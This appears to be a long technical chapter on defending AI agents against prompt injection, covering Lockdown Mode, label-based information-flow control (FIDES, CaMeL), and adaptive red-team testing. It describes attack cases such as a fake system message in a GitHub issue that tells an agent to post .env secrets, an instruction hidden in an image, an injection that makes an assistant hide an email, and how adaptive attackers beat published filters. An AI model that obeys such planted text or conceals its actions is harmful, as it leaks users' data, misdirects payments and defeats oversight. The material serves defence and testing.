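Lockdown Mode disables or limits features that an attacker could use to send data out. It restricts browsing to cached pages and turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research and file downloads for analysis. ChatGPT may also stop displaying images in ordinary answers. These limits apply whether or not a detector or the model recognises an attack. OpenAI first offered the mode to organisations and said it was meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection*, still presented it as a feature for the few people who might need it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, noted that the rollout included free accounts and thought the design looked "really good".

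Under the rule about asking, the loss of features makes sense for someone with very sensitive files, because *L* is so large that even a tiny probability justifies giving up live browsing. For most people, the loss isn't justified. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains how to turn the setting off for a single chat, so users don't have to choose once and for all. An application could also automatically lock a chat when the risk score rises. It would have to do so before the assistant made another request, since restrictions can't recover data that has already left.

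The help page also roughly ranks connected apps by risk for administrators of company accounts. It advises against enabling any action in an untrusted app, or write actions in a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data, but it can still bring in the sensitive data that an attacker wants. Administrators must make these choices themselves because Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off every app in a managed workspace. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change network access in Codex.

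OpenAI states that the mode addresses data theft but not every effect of an injection. Hostile text can still reach the model in a cached page or an uploaded file. If the user uploads an altered invoice, ChatGPT may repeat the account number ending in 4471, and the user may then make the payment through their own bank.

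## Carrying labels through to actions and stopping the dangerous ones

Information-flow control is an older computer security technique in which a program labels data on arrival, works out a label for everything derived from that data, and checks the labels before the data can have an effect. In an AI agent, the program checks them just before a sensitive action, which is a tool call that could do harm if an attacker chose it. The check doesn't depend on a risk score, which can miss a well-written fraud, or on the judgement of the model, which can follow an instruction even when its source is correctly marked.

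### Integrity, secrecy and the rule for combining them

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a piece of data, and a secrecy label records who may see it. The supplier's billing page, for example, is untrusted and public, while the company's record of approved suppliers is trusted and private.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label on each scale. If untrusted ranks above trusted, and private above public, the rule is:

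(*i*₁, *s*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *s*₂) = (max(*i*₁, *i*₂), max(*s*₁, *s*₂))

Here *i* is the integrity label, *s* is the secrecy label, and ⊔ is the join operation. A summary of the billing page and the supplier record is therefore both untrusted and private.

Costa and colleagues also describe finer labels made of sets of people. The integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data, so joining two labels takes the union of their lists. The secrecy label lists everyone who may read the data, so joining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. For example, if the user and the finance team may read a bank statement, and the user and the supplier may read an email, only the user may read a summary of both. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a similar scheme that labels the agent as well as the data. The agent can read a private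 code repository only if its secrecy label already includes that repository's tag.

Before a tool call, the application can make two checks:

- The integrity check passes if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- The secrecy check passes if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is everyone who will receive the data and *S* is everyone who may read it.

With only the secrecy check, an attacker can still trigger a tool but can't use it to send data to anyone outside *S*. The integrity check alone allows data to go to someone outside *S*, but only because of a trusted request, so the user presumably intended it. If the supplier's message asks the assistant to send three bank statements to an auditor who isn't in *S* for those statements, the secrecy check blocks the email even if the user typed "do whatever this message asks".

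### The invoice under the simplest version

An application usually can't tell which parts of the input influenced a model's output. The simplest approach is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. In the invoice case, the labels build up like this:

| New content | Its label | Combined label so far |
|---|---|---|
| The user's typed request to pay a named supplier | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
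| The pasted message from the supplier | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| The billing page | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private |
| The supplier record | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |

The model's payment request is untrusted, so the integrity check blocks it. This prevents a hidden sentence on the billing page from causing a payment, but it also prevents the user from getting the invoice paid. Reading the trusted supplier record doesn't make the request trusted, because a join never makes a label less restrictive.

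The main objection to information-flow control for agents is that one untrusted item can restrict the whole session. On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues found that, with no attack present, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of banking tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them. Anderson (2026), in *PrISM*, reports a similar trade-off for a strict version placed between an agent and its tools. It cut the worst-case attack success rate on another benchmark from 67.75% to 0.13%, "at the expense of autonomous utility".

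### Hidden variables and a second model without tools

The application can avoid restricting the session by keeping untrusted content out of the main model's input. Willison proposed the basic arrangement, called the dual LLM pattern. One model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so a hostile instruction can affect only the text this model produces.

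FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to this pattern. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part's label with the label of the main model's input so far. If a part would make the input's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the model only the name. Everything else stays visible, so an email's date might appear as usual while its body appears as `#read_emails_0.body`. The model can use the name as an argument in a later tool call, and FIDES replaces it with the stored value, which keeps its own label.

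The main model can also send a question and a list of variables to the quarantined model. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, whose label combines the labels of all the inputs. In one example from the paper, the user asks for three emails to be summarized and sent to a colleague on Slack. The main model gets the summary from the quarantined model as a variable and sends it to the colleague without reading it, so nothing in the emails can change the recipient or add another tool call.

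This makes it possible to pay the invoice:

1. The interface captures the pasted message separately from the typed request and stores it as an untrusted variable.
2. The application fetches the billing page and stores it as another variable.
3. The quarantined model extracts the amount from the page, and FIDES labels it untrusted.
4. The application looks up the account in the supplier record, using the name the user typed. Both the name and the record are trusted, so the account is too.
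5. The main model requests a payment to that account for the amount in the variable.

The payment tool's policy needs different rules for different arguments. It can require a trusted account and a trusted decision to pay, but accept an untrusted amount, perhaps up to a limit. This policy blocks payment to the account ending in 4471, because every copy of that account number is inside an untrusted variable.

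If the assistant looks up the account using a supplier name from the page instead of the typed request, the label rule marks the account as untrusted, even though it came from the company's own record. This is correct, because whoever wrote the page would have chosen which supplier gets paid.

In some tasks, the main model needs information from untrusted text to choose its next step. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, and record that restriction in the label. A developer can then let the main model act on a short answer but not on free text. For the invoice, the quarantined model could choose from a list of 40 approved suppliers. That answer carries about 5.3 bits of information, and a hostile page could redirect the payment only to another supplier on the list.

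Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, but it can still cause a loss if the question is badly chosen. If the assistant asks whether a supplier has confirmed its new account, one false "yes" is enough for the attack to succeed. Developers therefore have to consider what an answer will trigger as well as how long it is.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

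The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. AgentDojo divides its tasks among four simulated settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Hidden variables only, with checks | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
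| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the unprotected one. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or calling tools it didn't need. Completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. Newer models may lose less, but some of the loss is intentional because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

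Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The attacks on FIDES could succeed because its main model could still choose to open an untrusted variable. With checks, Costa and colleagues count no successful attacks against either agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed such cases by hand and rejected them. Across all the agents, they rejected cases where the policy had already blocked the tool, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only some text. The count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker could still have influenced some of the output.

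The researchers also labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clean test of the enforcement, but a real developer has to choose labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

Information can also leak through the agent's choice of actions. If the agent opens one page when a balance is high and another when it is low, an observer who sees which page it opens learns whether the balance is high or low, even though the agent never discloses the figure. FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would prevent it, but that rule would effectively forbid the agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

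### Microsoft's release and the GitHub issue

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent can read the reports, read and write project files, and post public comments. An attacker submits an ordinary-looking bug report that ends with a fake system message, with instructions to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords and keys, and post the contents as a reply.

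The agent's defences work as follows:

1. The tool that reads issues labels the whole report untrusted and public.
2. The main model reads the report as ordinary text, because the example turns off hidden variables. Suppose the fake message fools it.
3. The model asks to read `.env`. The framework allows this and labels the contents private, so the run is now both untrusted and private.
4. The model tries to post the contents. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.
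5. If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file instead, the framework would have stopped that call too, because the file-writing tool has the setting `accepts_untrusted=False`.

With hidden variables on, which is the default, the main model would not see the fake message at all.

It is unclear whether the agent could post a comment after reading the hostile issue but before reading anything private. According to the announcement, FIDES blocks posting while any untrusted content is in scope, but the sample code gives the comment tool only a secrecy limit. Microsoft's documentation describes a list of tools that may run in an untrusted context, and the example lists only the tool that reads issues, which suggests that the framework would block the comment. But the tool that reads files isn't on the list either, and in the walkthrough it runs after the hostile issue has arrived.

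If the framework allows the comment, an attacker could make the agent post a false fix or a malicious link under the project's name without accessing any secret. A developer can set `accepts_untrusted=False` on the comment tool and test the setting with a planted issue. The agent would then need approval for any comment it writes after reading an issue directly, and replying to issues is a large part of its job.

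The treatment of unlabelled tools is also confusing. According to the Microsoft announcement, the framework treats them as trusted and public. The documentation gives the default for their output as untrusted and public, which is safer for integrity, but elsewhere describes an unlabelled tool as inheriting the combined label of its inputs. Developers should therefore label every tool explicitly and check the result in the version they install.

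Every stated default treats unlabelled output as public. If a developer forgot to label a tool that reads the user's mailbox, the secrecy limit on the comment tool would not stop the agent from posting the mail. Treating unlabelled output as private would be safer but would block more calls. Microsoft also offers a mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so developers can find missing labels and unnecessary restrictions before turning on enforcement.

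### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also separates the model that plans from the model that reads. The planning model writes the whole task as a short program, using only the user's request. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
page    = open(link_1)
amount  = extract(page, "amount due", number)
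account = supplier_record(typed_name).account
pay(account, amount)
```

Software called an interpreter runs the program line by line. It records each value's sources and who may read the value, and checks a policy before every tool call. The `extract` step uses a quarantined model. As with any plan fixed in advance, a hostile page can change a value but can't add a step. The program can include a condition, such as paying only if the amount is below a limit, but the planning model has to write both outcomes before anyone opens the page.

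FIDES chooses its steps as it goes, so it can handle a task whose next step depends on a short answer from untrusted text. CaMeL's program is easier to inspect in advance, but less suitable when the user can't describe the task until the assistant has read something. In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent. The 46% average for FIDES with hidden variables and no second model gives a rough idea of how much planning without seeing tool results hurts performance, though that agent is simpler than CaMeL.

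*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using the system in companies, points out that CaMeL's programming language makes it difficult to prove where information can go. The language is a restricted form of Python that still allows errors to redirect a program and variables to change type. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and limits on repetition. It also compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the computer. If a sandbox allows email, an injection can still send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check the data and recipient of each message.

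Neither FIDES nor CaMeL can check whether untrusted data is true. If someone changes the invoice total from £5,000 to £5,900, the extracted amount will be wrong but correctly labelled. A hostile email can also make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, which the user may then act on. A policy can reject amounts above the total on a purchase order, or require every argument to be trusted, but the second rule would prevent the assistant from using any amount from a web page.

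The main model can also make a poor choice among permitted actions without any attack. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw a large payment, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's hidden description. The change broke no rule because every value that influenced the decision was trusted.

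### Coarser limits from Meta and Chrome

Developers can restrict an agent without tracking every value. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in 2025, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities in a session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. The office assistant needs all three to pay the invoice, so under this rule a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

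The rule is easy to apply in a design review because it requires no labels on individual values. But an agent with only two abilities can still cause harm. For example, the GitHub agent could post a malicious link it found in an issue even without access to private files. The rule also doesn't distinguish a payment to an approved account from one to a stranger, while a policy on the account argument can.

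Google announced two related safeguards for Chrome's Gemini agent in December 2025. The first limits the agent to web origins (roughly, websites as the browser identifies them) that are relevant to the task. The agent may read all of these origins but click and type on only some of them. In the invoice case, this could stop a click on the pop-up from taking the agent to the advertiser's site. It would not protect against a false account number on the supplier's own site, because the agent has to be allowed to use that origin.

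The second safeguard is a separate model that checks whether each proposed action fits the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the raw page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Like the quarantined model in FIDES, it makes an important decision less exposed to hostile text. But the model can still misjudge an action, and a payment to the wrong account may look like a reasonable step towards paying an invoice. Chrome also asks the user to confirm certain actions, including purchases.

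### Provenance binding when a tool decodes an image

Labels protect an action only if every tool that brings in outside content applies them. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which an attacker hides an instruction in the pixels or metadata of a company logo in an email signature. A text filter finds nothing, but a tool later decodes the image and returns the instruction as text. The agent that receives this text may then pass it to a second agent, which treats it as ordinary output from another agent.

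Their defence labels the text untrusted as soon as the tool decodes it. It runs in the layer that connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The layer signs each label with a secret key, so another agent can't change it without invalidating the signature. The layer also keeps its own record of what has entered each agent's context and checks that record before any critical call.

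The record is necessary because a compromised agent can present a genuine label for the wrong data. For example, it could read a harmless settings file, receive a signed "trusted" label, and attach that label to a call that the hidden instruction had caused. The signature would be valid, but the layer would block the call because it had recorded decoded text entering the context.

Yocam and colleagues tested 24 hidden instructions. Without a defence, all of them caused a leak. 62.5% got past each of two text filters, and none got past the labelling system, which used signed labels. A simpler system with unsigned labels also stopped all 24. The signatures helped only when a label passed through an untrusted agent to a separate system that couldn't see the original record. A company running one assistant in one application would therefore gain most of the protection from labelling decoded text.

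The tests used one logo and a very small model, though the blocking decision doesn't depend on the model. Blocking requires a complete list of decoding tools. When the researchers left one tool off the list, the system treated its output as trusted and the attack succeeded. The system also doesn't record text that agents exchange outside the monitored layer.

Treating all decoded text as untrusted also blocks legitimate work. The system stopped one of three ordinary tasks, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. All three tasks succeeded after the researchers added a logged step in which an authorised person or policy marks a single value as trusted. An invoice number, for example, could be checked against an existing purchase order. Approving an account number just because it matches the image would defeat the protection, since the image may be the source of the fraud.

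### PROVISO and learned decisions

Most of these systems apply a written rule and block any action that breaks it. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network to choose between the agent's proposed action and an alternative. Their running example is also an invoice. The user asks the agent to pay account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. The amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. A defence that only blocks the payment to C leaves the bill unpaid, while PROVISO can choose to pay B.

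PROVISO represents trusted and outside content separately. It learns from examples in which the outcome of each choice is known, and its developers don't give it the rule about recipients. On AgentDojo, the agent, running on the open model Gemma 4, first tried two complete approaches to the task in copies of the test environment, and PROVISO then chose one. The table compares it with three of the other defences that Yan and colleagues tested. BIPIA, like SecAlign, helps a model separate instructions from data, and Tool Filter removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need.

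| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacker's goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVISO | 87.6% | 85.4% | 0.28% |
| SecAlign | 88.7% | 83.4% | 3.46% |
| BIPIA | 84.5% | 81.3% | 0.20% |
| Tool Filter | 71.1% | 67.2% | 0.95% |

These completion rates are much higher than those for FIDES, but the tests used different models and agent setups. PROVISO also benefits from trying actions out before committing to them, which many real tasks don't allow. An assistant can edit a copy of a document in two ways and keep the better version, but it can't try out a bank transfer unless the bank provides a realistic test system.

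In a quarter of cases in a separate payment test, Yan and colleagues made notes and ledger links conflict with the invoice the user had authorised. PROVISO achieved the right result in about 88% of cases and made unsafe transfers in less than 0.4%. That is good for a learned system, but even a small rate of unsafe transfers is hard to justify for large payments when a fixed rule on the account could prevent them. PROVISO also needs labelled outcomes for each new setting, and its developers didn't test it against attacks designed to fool it. It seems most useful for choosing among actions that a fixed policy already allows.

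### Approval prompts that people may not read

When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the simplest remedy is to ask the user to approve it. The Microsoft release can ask automatically, but the user's approval overrides the label, so the protection depends on the user's attention. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, the habit of approving without reading, which the Model Spec also describes. They also warn that attackers may manipulate the person approving.

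According to Mistral's documentation for its coding agent, Vibe, many approval prompts concern "actions you approve anyway". Vibe has a mode that skips those prompts but still asks about risky actions. This is a vendor's description with no figures, and it doesn't show how often people approve a harmful action. It does suggest that users find the prompts tiresome enough for Mistral to add a way to skip some of them.

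The AgentDojo results give a rough idea of how many approval prompts a policy could cause. On harmless workspace tasks, the checks reduced the ordinary agent's completion rate by 38 percentage points. If the agent had asked for approval instead of stopping, users might have had to approve a harmless action in at least 38 of every 100 tasks. FIDES lost only 4.5 points on the same tasks. In banking, the ordinary agent lost 61 points and FIDES lost 12.5. These are only estimates, because Costa and colleagues didn't test approvals and an agent can sometimes find another route after a block. But they suggest that hiding untrusted content could greatly reduce unnecessary prompts.

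Asking less often isn't enough if the question is uninformative. The Microsoft prompt names the tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft acknowledges that its approvals are coarse. A message that the payment tool was blocked because of untrusted context doesn't tell the user what to check. If the assistant needs a decision about the account on the pop-up, a more useful prompt would contain the following:

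| What to show | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Pay £5,000 to the account ending in 4471 |
| The source of each important value | The amount is from the billing page. The account is from a picture that an advertising company supplied |
| Any conflict with a trusted record | The supplier record has an account ending in 0926 |
| The reason for asking | Content from outside the company can't choose where a payment goes |
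| What happens if the answer is wrong | The bank may be unable to recover the money |
| The choices | Pay the account on record, or wait while you call the supplier on a known number |

The application should write the approval prompt from its own records. If the main model writes it after reading the page, an attacker may be able to influence the explanation as well as the action. Any outside text in the prompt should be short and clearly marked. The approval should cover only the values shown, so if the amount or account changes afterwards, the application has to ask again.

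The choices deliberately leave out paying the new account. If the supplier really has changed banks, someone can update the supplier record after the telephone call, and the assistant can then make the payment under the usual rule. This is slower than an "Approve" button, but it stops a user in a hurry from sending the money to a stranger with one click.

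## Testing the defence against attackers who adapt

Even if the invoice assistant's rules, labels and approval prompts stop every attack its developer thought of, an attacker can try something else. The developer therefore also needs to test with adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised with knowledge of the defence. Some defences that let through only 1 or 2% of a fixed set of attacks failed more than 90% of the time once the attacker adapted.

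### A test plan for the invoice assistant

The plan starts with a list of every channel through which outside content can reach the model. For each channel, the developer writes down a harmful outcome that software can check for and a harmless task that looks similar.

| Channel | Harmful outcome | Similar harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted text | Money reaches an account outside the supplier record | Follow a colleague's pasted checklist |
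| Link | A request carries text from the mailbox to an unknown server | Open an invoice at a unique private address |
| Web page or PDF | The payment exceeds the purchase order | Read payment terms behind a "show details" button |
| Email | A bank statement goes to an outsider | Send a statement to the company's own accountant |
| Screenshot | A click approves a payment the user didn't request | Close a cookie notice |
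| Memory | A stored note changes a later payment | Remember which day the user prefers to pay |

The harmless tasks in a test matter as much as the attacks, because a filter that rejects every message containing bank details would score perfectly on the attacks but would also stop the assistant from paying anyone.

Testers should look for the harmful outcome in a practice bank's ledger, the outgoing mail or the network log, not in the assistant's written answer, because Lan and colleagues found that the answer rarely gave any sign of a leak. If a language model judges the results, a person should check a sample of its verdicts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks can fool such judges, and they checked all of their own successful attacks by hand.

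The developer should also confirm that the assistant can carry out the attacker's task when the user asks for it directly. If an assistant can't operate a bank's transfer form, its failure to pay the attacker isn't evidence that the defence works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) checked this in *AUTOPI* by giving their test agent each attacker's task as an ordinary request, up to 50 times.

Testing can start with known attacks, which take little effort to run. After that, an automated attacker can write an injection, see how the assistant responds, and revise it repeatedly. Human testers should then try too, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving them details of the defences. The developer should set the number of attempts per scenario in advance and report it with the results, because a defence that survives ten attempts may not survive five hundred. Automated attempts take fairly little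 computing time. In the tests by Damianakis and Psounis, each one took about 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor with an open model, so 529 attempts at one scenario would take a little over five minutes. Testing a commercial model would also incur usage fees.

If the defence is a fixed rule outside the model, rewording the attack is rarely a useful test. When the application labels every web page as untrusted, a more persuasive page gets the same label. Damianakis and Psounis note that rewriting injections can't test designs such as CaMeL for this reason. The tester should instead look for a tool whose output arrives without a label, an approved address that forwards data elsewhere, or a value that the policy accepts from untrusted text. In the invoice case, the amount is an obvious place to start.

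The developer should repeat the tests after any change to the model, tools, system prompt or filters. Attacks that worked before are worth saving and reusing, and each needs several runs because results vary. But a new version that resists all the saved attacks may have been fixed only against those attacks, so the developer must also search for new ones again.

### What to count

Four measures cover most of what a developer needs:

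- **Success per attempt** is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts.
- **Success per scenario** is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts.
- **Task completion** is the share of the user's tasks that the assistant finishes correctly, measured both with and without attacks.
- **False blocks** are harmless tasks in which the defence stops a legitimate action, removes content the task needs or asks an unnecessary question, as a share of all harmless tasks.

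Published reports call both of the first two "attack success rate", though they can rank two assistants in opposite orders. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios:

| | Successful attempts | Success per attempt | Success per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 50, all in one scenario | 5% | 10% |
| Assistant B | 10, one in each scenario | 1% | 100% |

Assistant A has one serious vulnerability, which its developer can probably find and fix. Assistant B looks safer on any single attempt, but an attacker who keeps trying can get whatever they want from it.

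Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. This is good evidence that the safeguards helped, but it doesn't show how many of the environments the attacker eventually broke.

A report of zero successful attacks also needs to include the number of attempts. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 0.5% or higher, a developer therefore needs about 600 attempts, all of which fail, and the result applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

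Reporting task completion alongside attack success shows how much a defence interferes with harmless tasks. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed them against the same agent protected by one of three defences (Progent, DRIFT or ROPE). Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections worked again, and the defences lowered the completion of harmless tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacker did not adapt the injections to the defences, so the real success rates could be higher.

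### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, let through 2%.

The researchers used several kinds of attack, all based on a loop of proposing an attack, scoring it and using the score to improve the next one. In one, a language model suggested changes to a collection of injections, and the program kept the most promising ones. In another, they trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it for success. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

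| Defence | How it works | Success under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised safety text to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate fields | Every case tested |
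| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the right answer | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a classifier | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

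RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model. The other ten defences deal with prompt injection, at least in these tests.

The filters failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary office procedure. A classifier that flagged them would also flag a lot of genuine business mail. MELON failed because it assumes that an injection will cause the same action whatever the user asked for, and the attacker found injections that took effect only during the real task.

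These results are severe, but they don't show that the defences are useless. The attackers had a large computing budget and, against the filters, received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster who sends one email to an accounts department gets much less information. Nasr and colleagues say that filters can still block unsophisticated attacks. The version of spotlighting they describe uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against, so the result doesn't establish how well encoding the text would work. Each defence also faced a different test, so the table is a poor guide to which one is best.

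The study does show that the original tests were very little help in judging how the defences would hold up against determined attackers. The designers had mostly tested their defences against old attacks, or against general-purpose search methods that nobody had adapted to the defence. Training on a fixed collection of attacks seems especially weak. In earlier work on image classifiers, training gave meaningful protection only when the researchers kept generating new attacks throughout the process. GPT-Red is based on the same idea.

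On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants succeeded in all of them. This result compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program. A company that can't hold a competition can still ask the people who built a defence to spend a few days trying to break it, since they know best where it is weak.

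### Why the range of attacks matters

Even an adaptive attacker can give too favourable a result by sticking to a few tricks. Suppose that *C* is the set of all kinds of attack, *S* is the part of it that a test covers, and *R* is the share of scenarios in which the assistant survives a given kind. An attacker will choose whichever kind works best, so the assistant is only as strong as its lowest *R*. A test that covers only *S* can miss that minimum:

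min *R* over *S* ≥ min *R* over *C*

The two sides are equal only if the test happens to include an attack as strong as the best one available.

Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but it withstood an attacker limited to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, in only 36%. The first attacker could also use that technique but apparently didn't explore it thoroughly.

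Their own system, AutoPI, works through a catalogue of 34 techniques, divided into 132 narrower ones. A language model writes an injection for each and revises those that fail. They compared AutoPI with other automated attackers on AgentDojo, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates below are for roughly equal or less computation, while the technique counts come from each attacker's longest run.

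| Attacker | Success per scenario | Techniques that worked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill, trained by trial and error | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, revising one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner, using a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, trying the whole catalogue | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The most successful attacker was also very repetitive, since more than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. This attacker is useful for testing how easily an assistant can be compromised, but a model or filter trained only on its output would mostly learn to recognise authority claims.

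Some evidence suggests that narrow training does harm. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added automatically generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis also report a finding directly relevant to the invoice assistant. In Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 5.5, training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. A developer who tested only web pages and email would have seen an improvement and missed the new problem.

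The coverage figures depend on a catalogue that Damianakis and Psounis wrote themselves and on a language model's judgement of which techniques each injection used. AutoPI also stopped at its first success in each scenario, so it probably missed some techniques that would have worked.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model from October 2026, was a stronger target. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios against it, with up to 529 attempts at each. A single fixed attack broke 4, and the two trained attackers broke 5 each. This is a good result for Haiku 5.5, but differences of one or two scenarios are too small to rank the attackers. The comparison left out the strongest current models because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have cost too much.

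### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Another large test relied on human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with the success rate per attempt ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

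Participants could write in one place that an outsider might control, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker wanted the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The harmful action resembled the assistant's normal work, so a simple check for unrelated actions would probably not have caught it.

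In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to succeed. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether its final answer concealed this. The requirement is realistic, because users rarely read a long record of tool calls, but it lowers the headline figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those met the other conditions. For Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of the attempts in which it took the harmful action met them, which implies that it did so in roughly 2% of all attempts. The true share may be higher, because participants chose which attempts to submit for judging.

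When testing payments, the developer should count an attack as successful if the assistant sends the money, whether or not it reports doing so. An honest report that £5,000 has gone to a stranger is useful, but by then it may be too late to recover the money.

The best model, Opus 4.5, looks considerably weaker when results are counted by scenario. Dziemian and colleagues found that participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, not counting four trial scenarios. Across all models, attempts succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%) than against agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%).

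Attacks that beat the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were also the most likely to work on other models. The 44 such attacks in the final collection worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks collected from the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests with attacks made for a weak model may therefore conclude that a system is safer than it is.

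The design favoured the attacker in some ways and the model in others. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The organisers switched off vendors' extra filters, and most of the models ran without their reasoning mode. But each attacker had only one turn, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over several messages. Participants also divided their effort unevenly among models and scenarios, although they didn't know which model they were attacking. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

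### What repeated attempts add up to

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At 0.5%, this gives about 63% after 200 attempts. At 8.5%, it gives about 91% after only 27.

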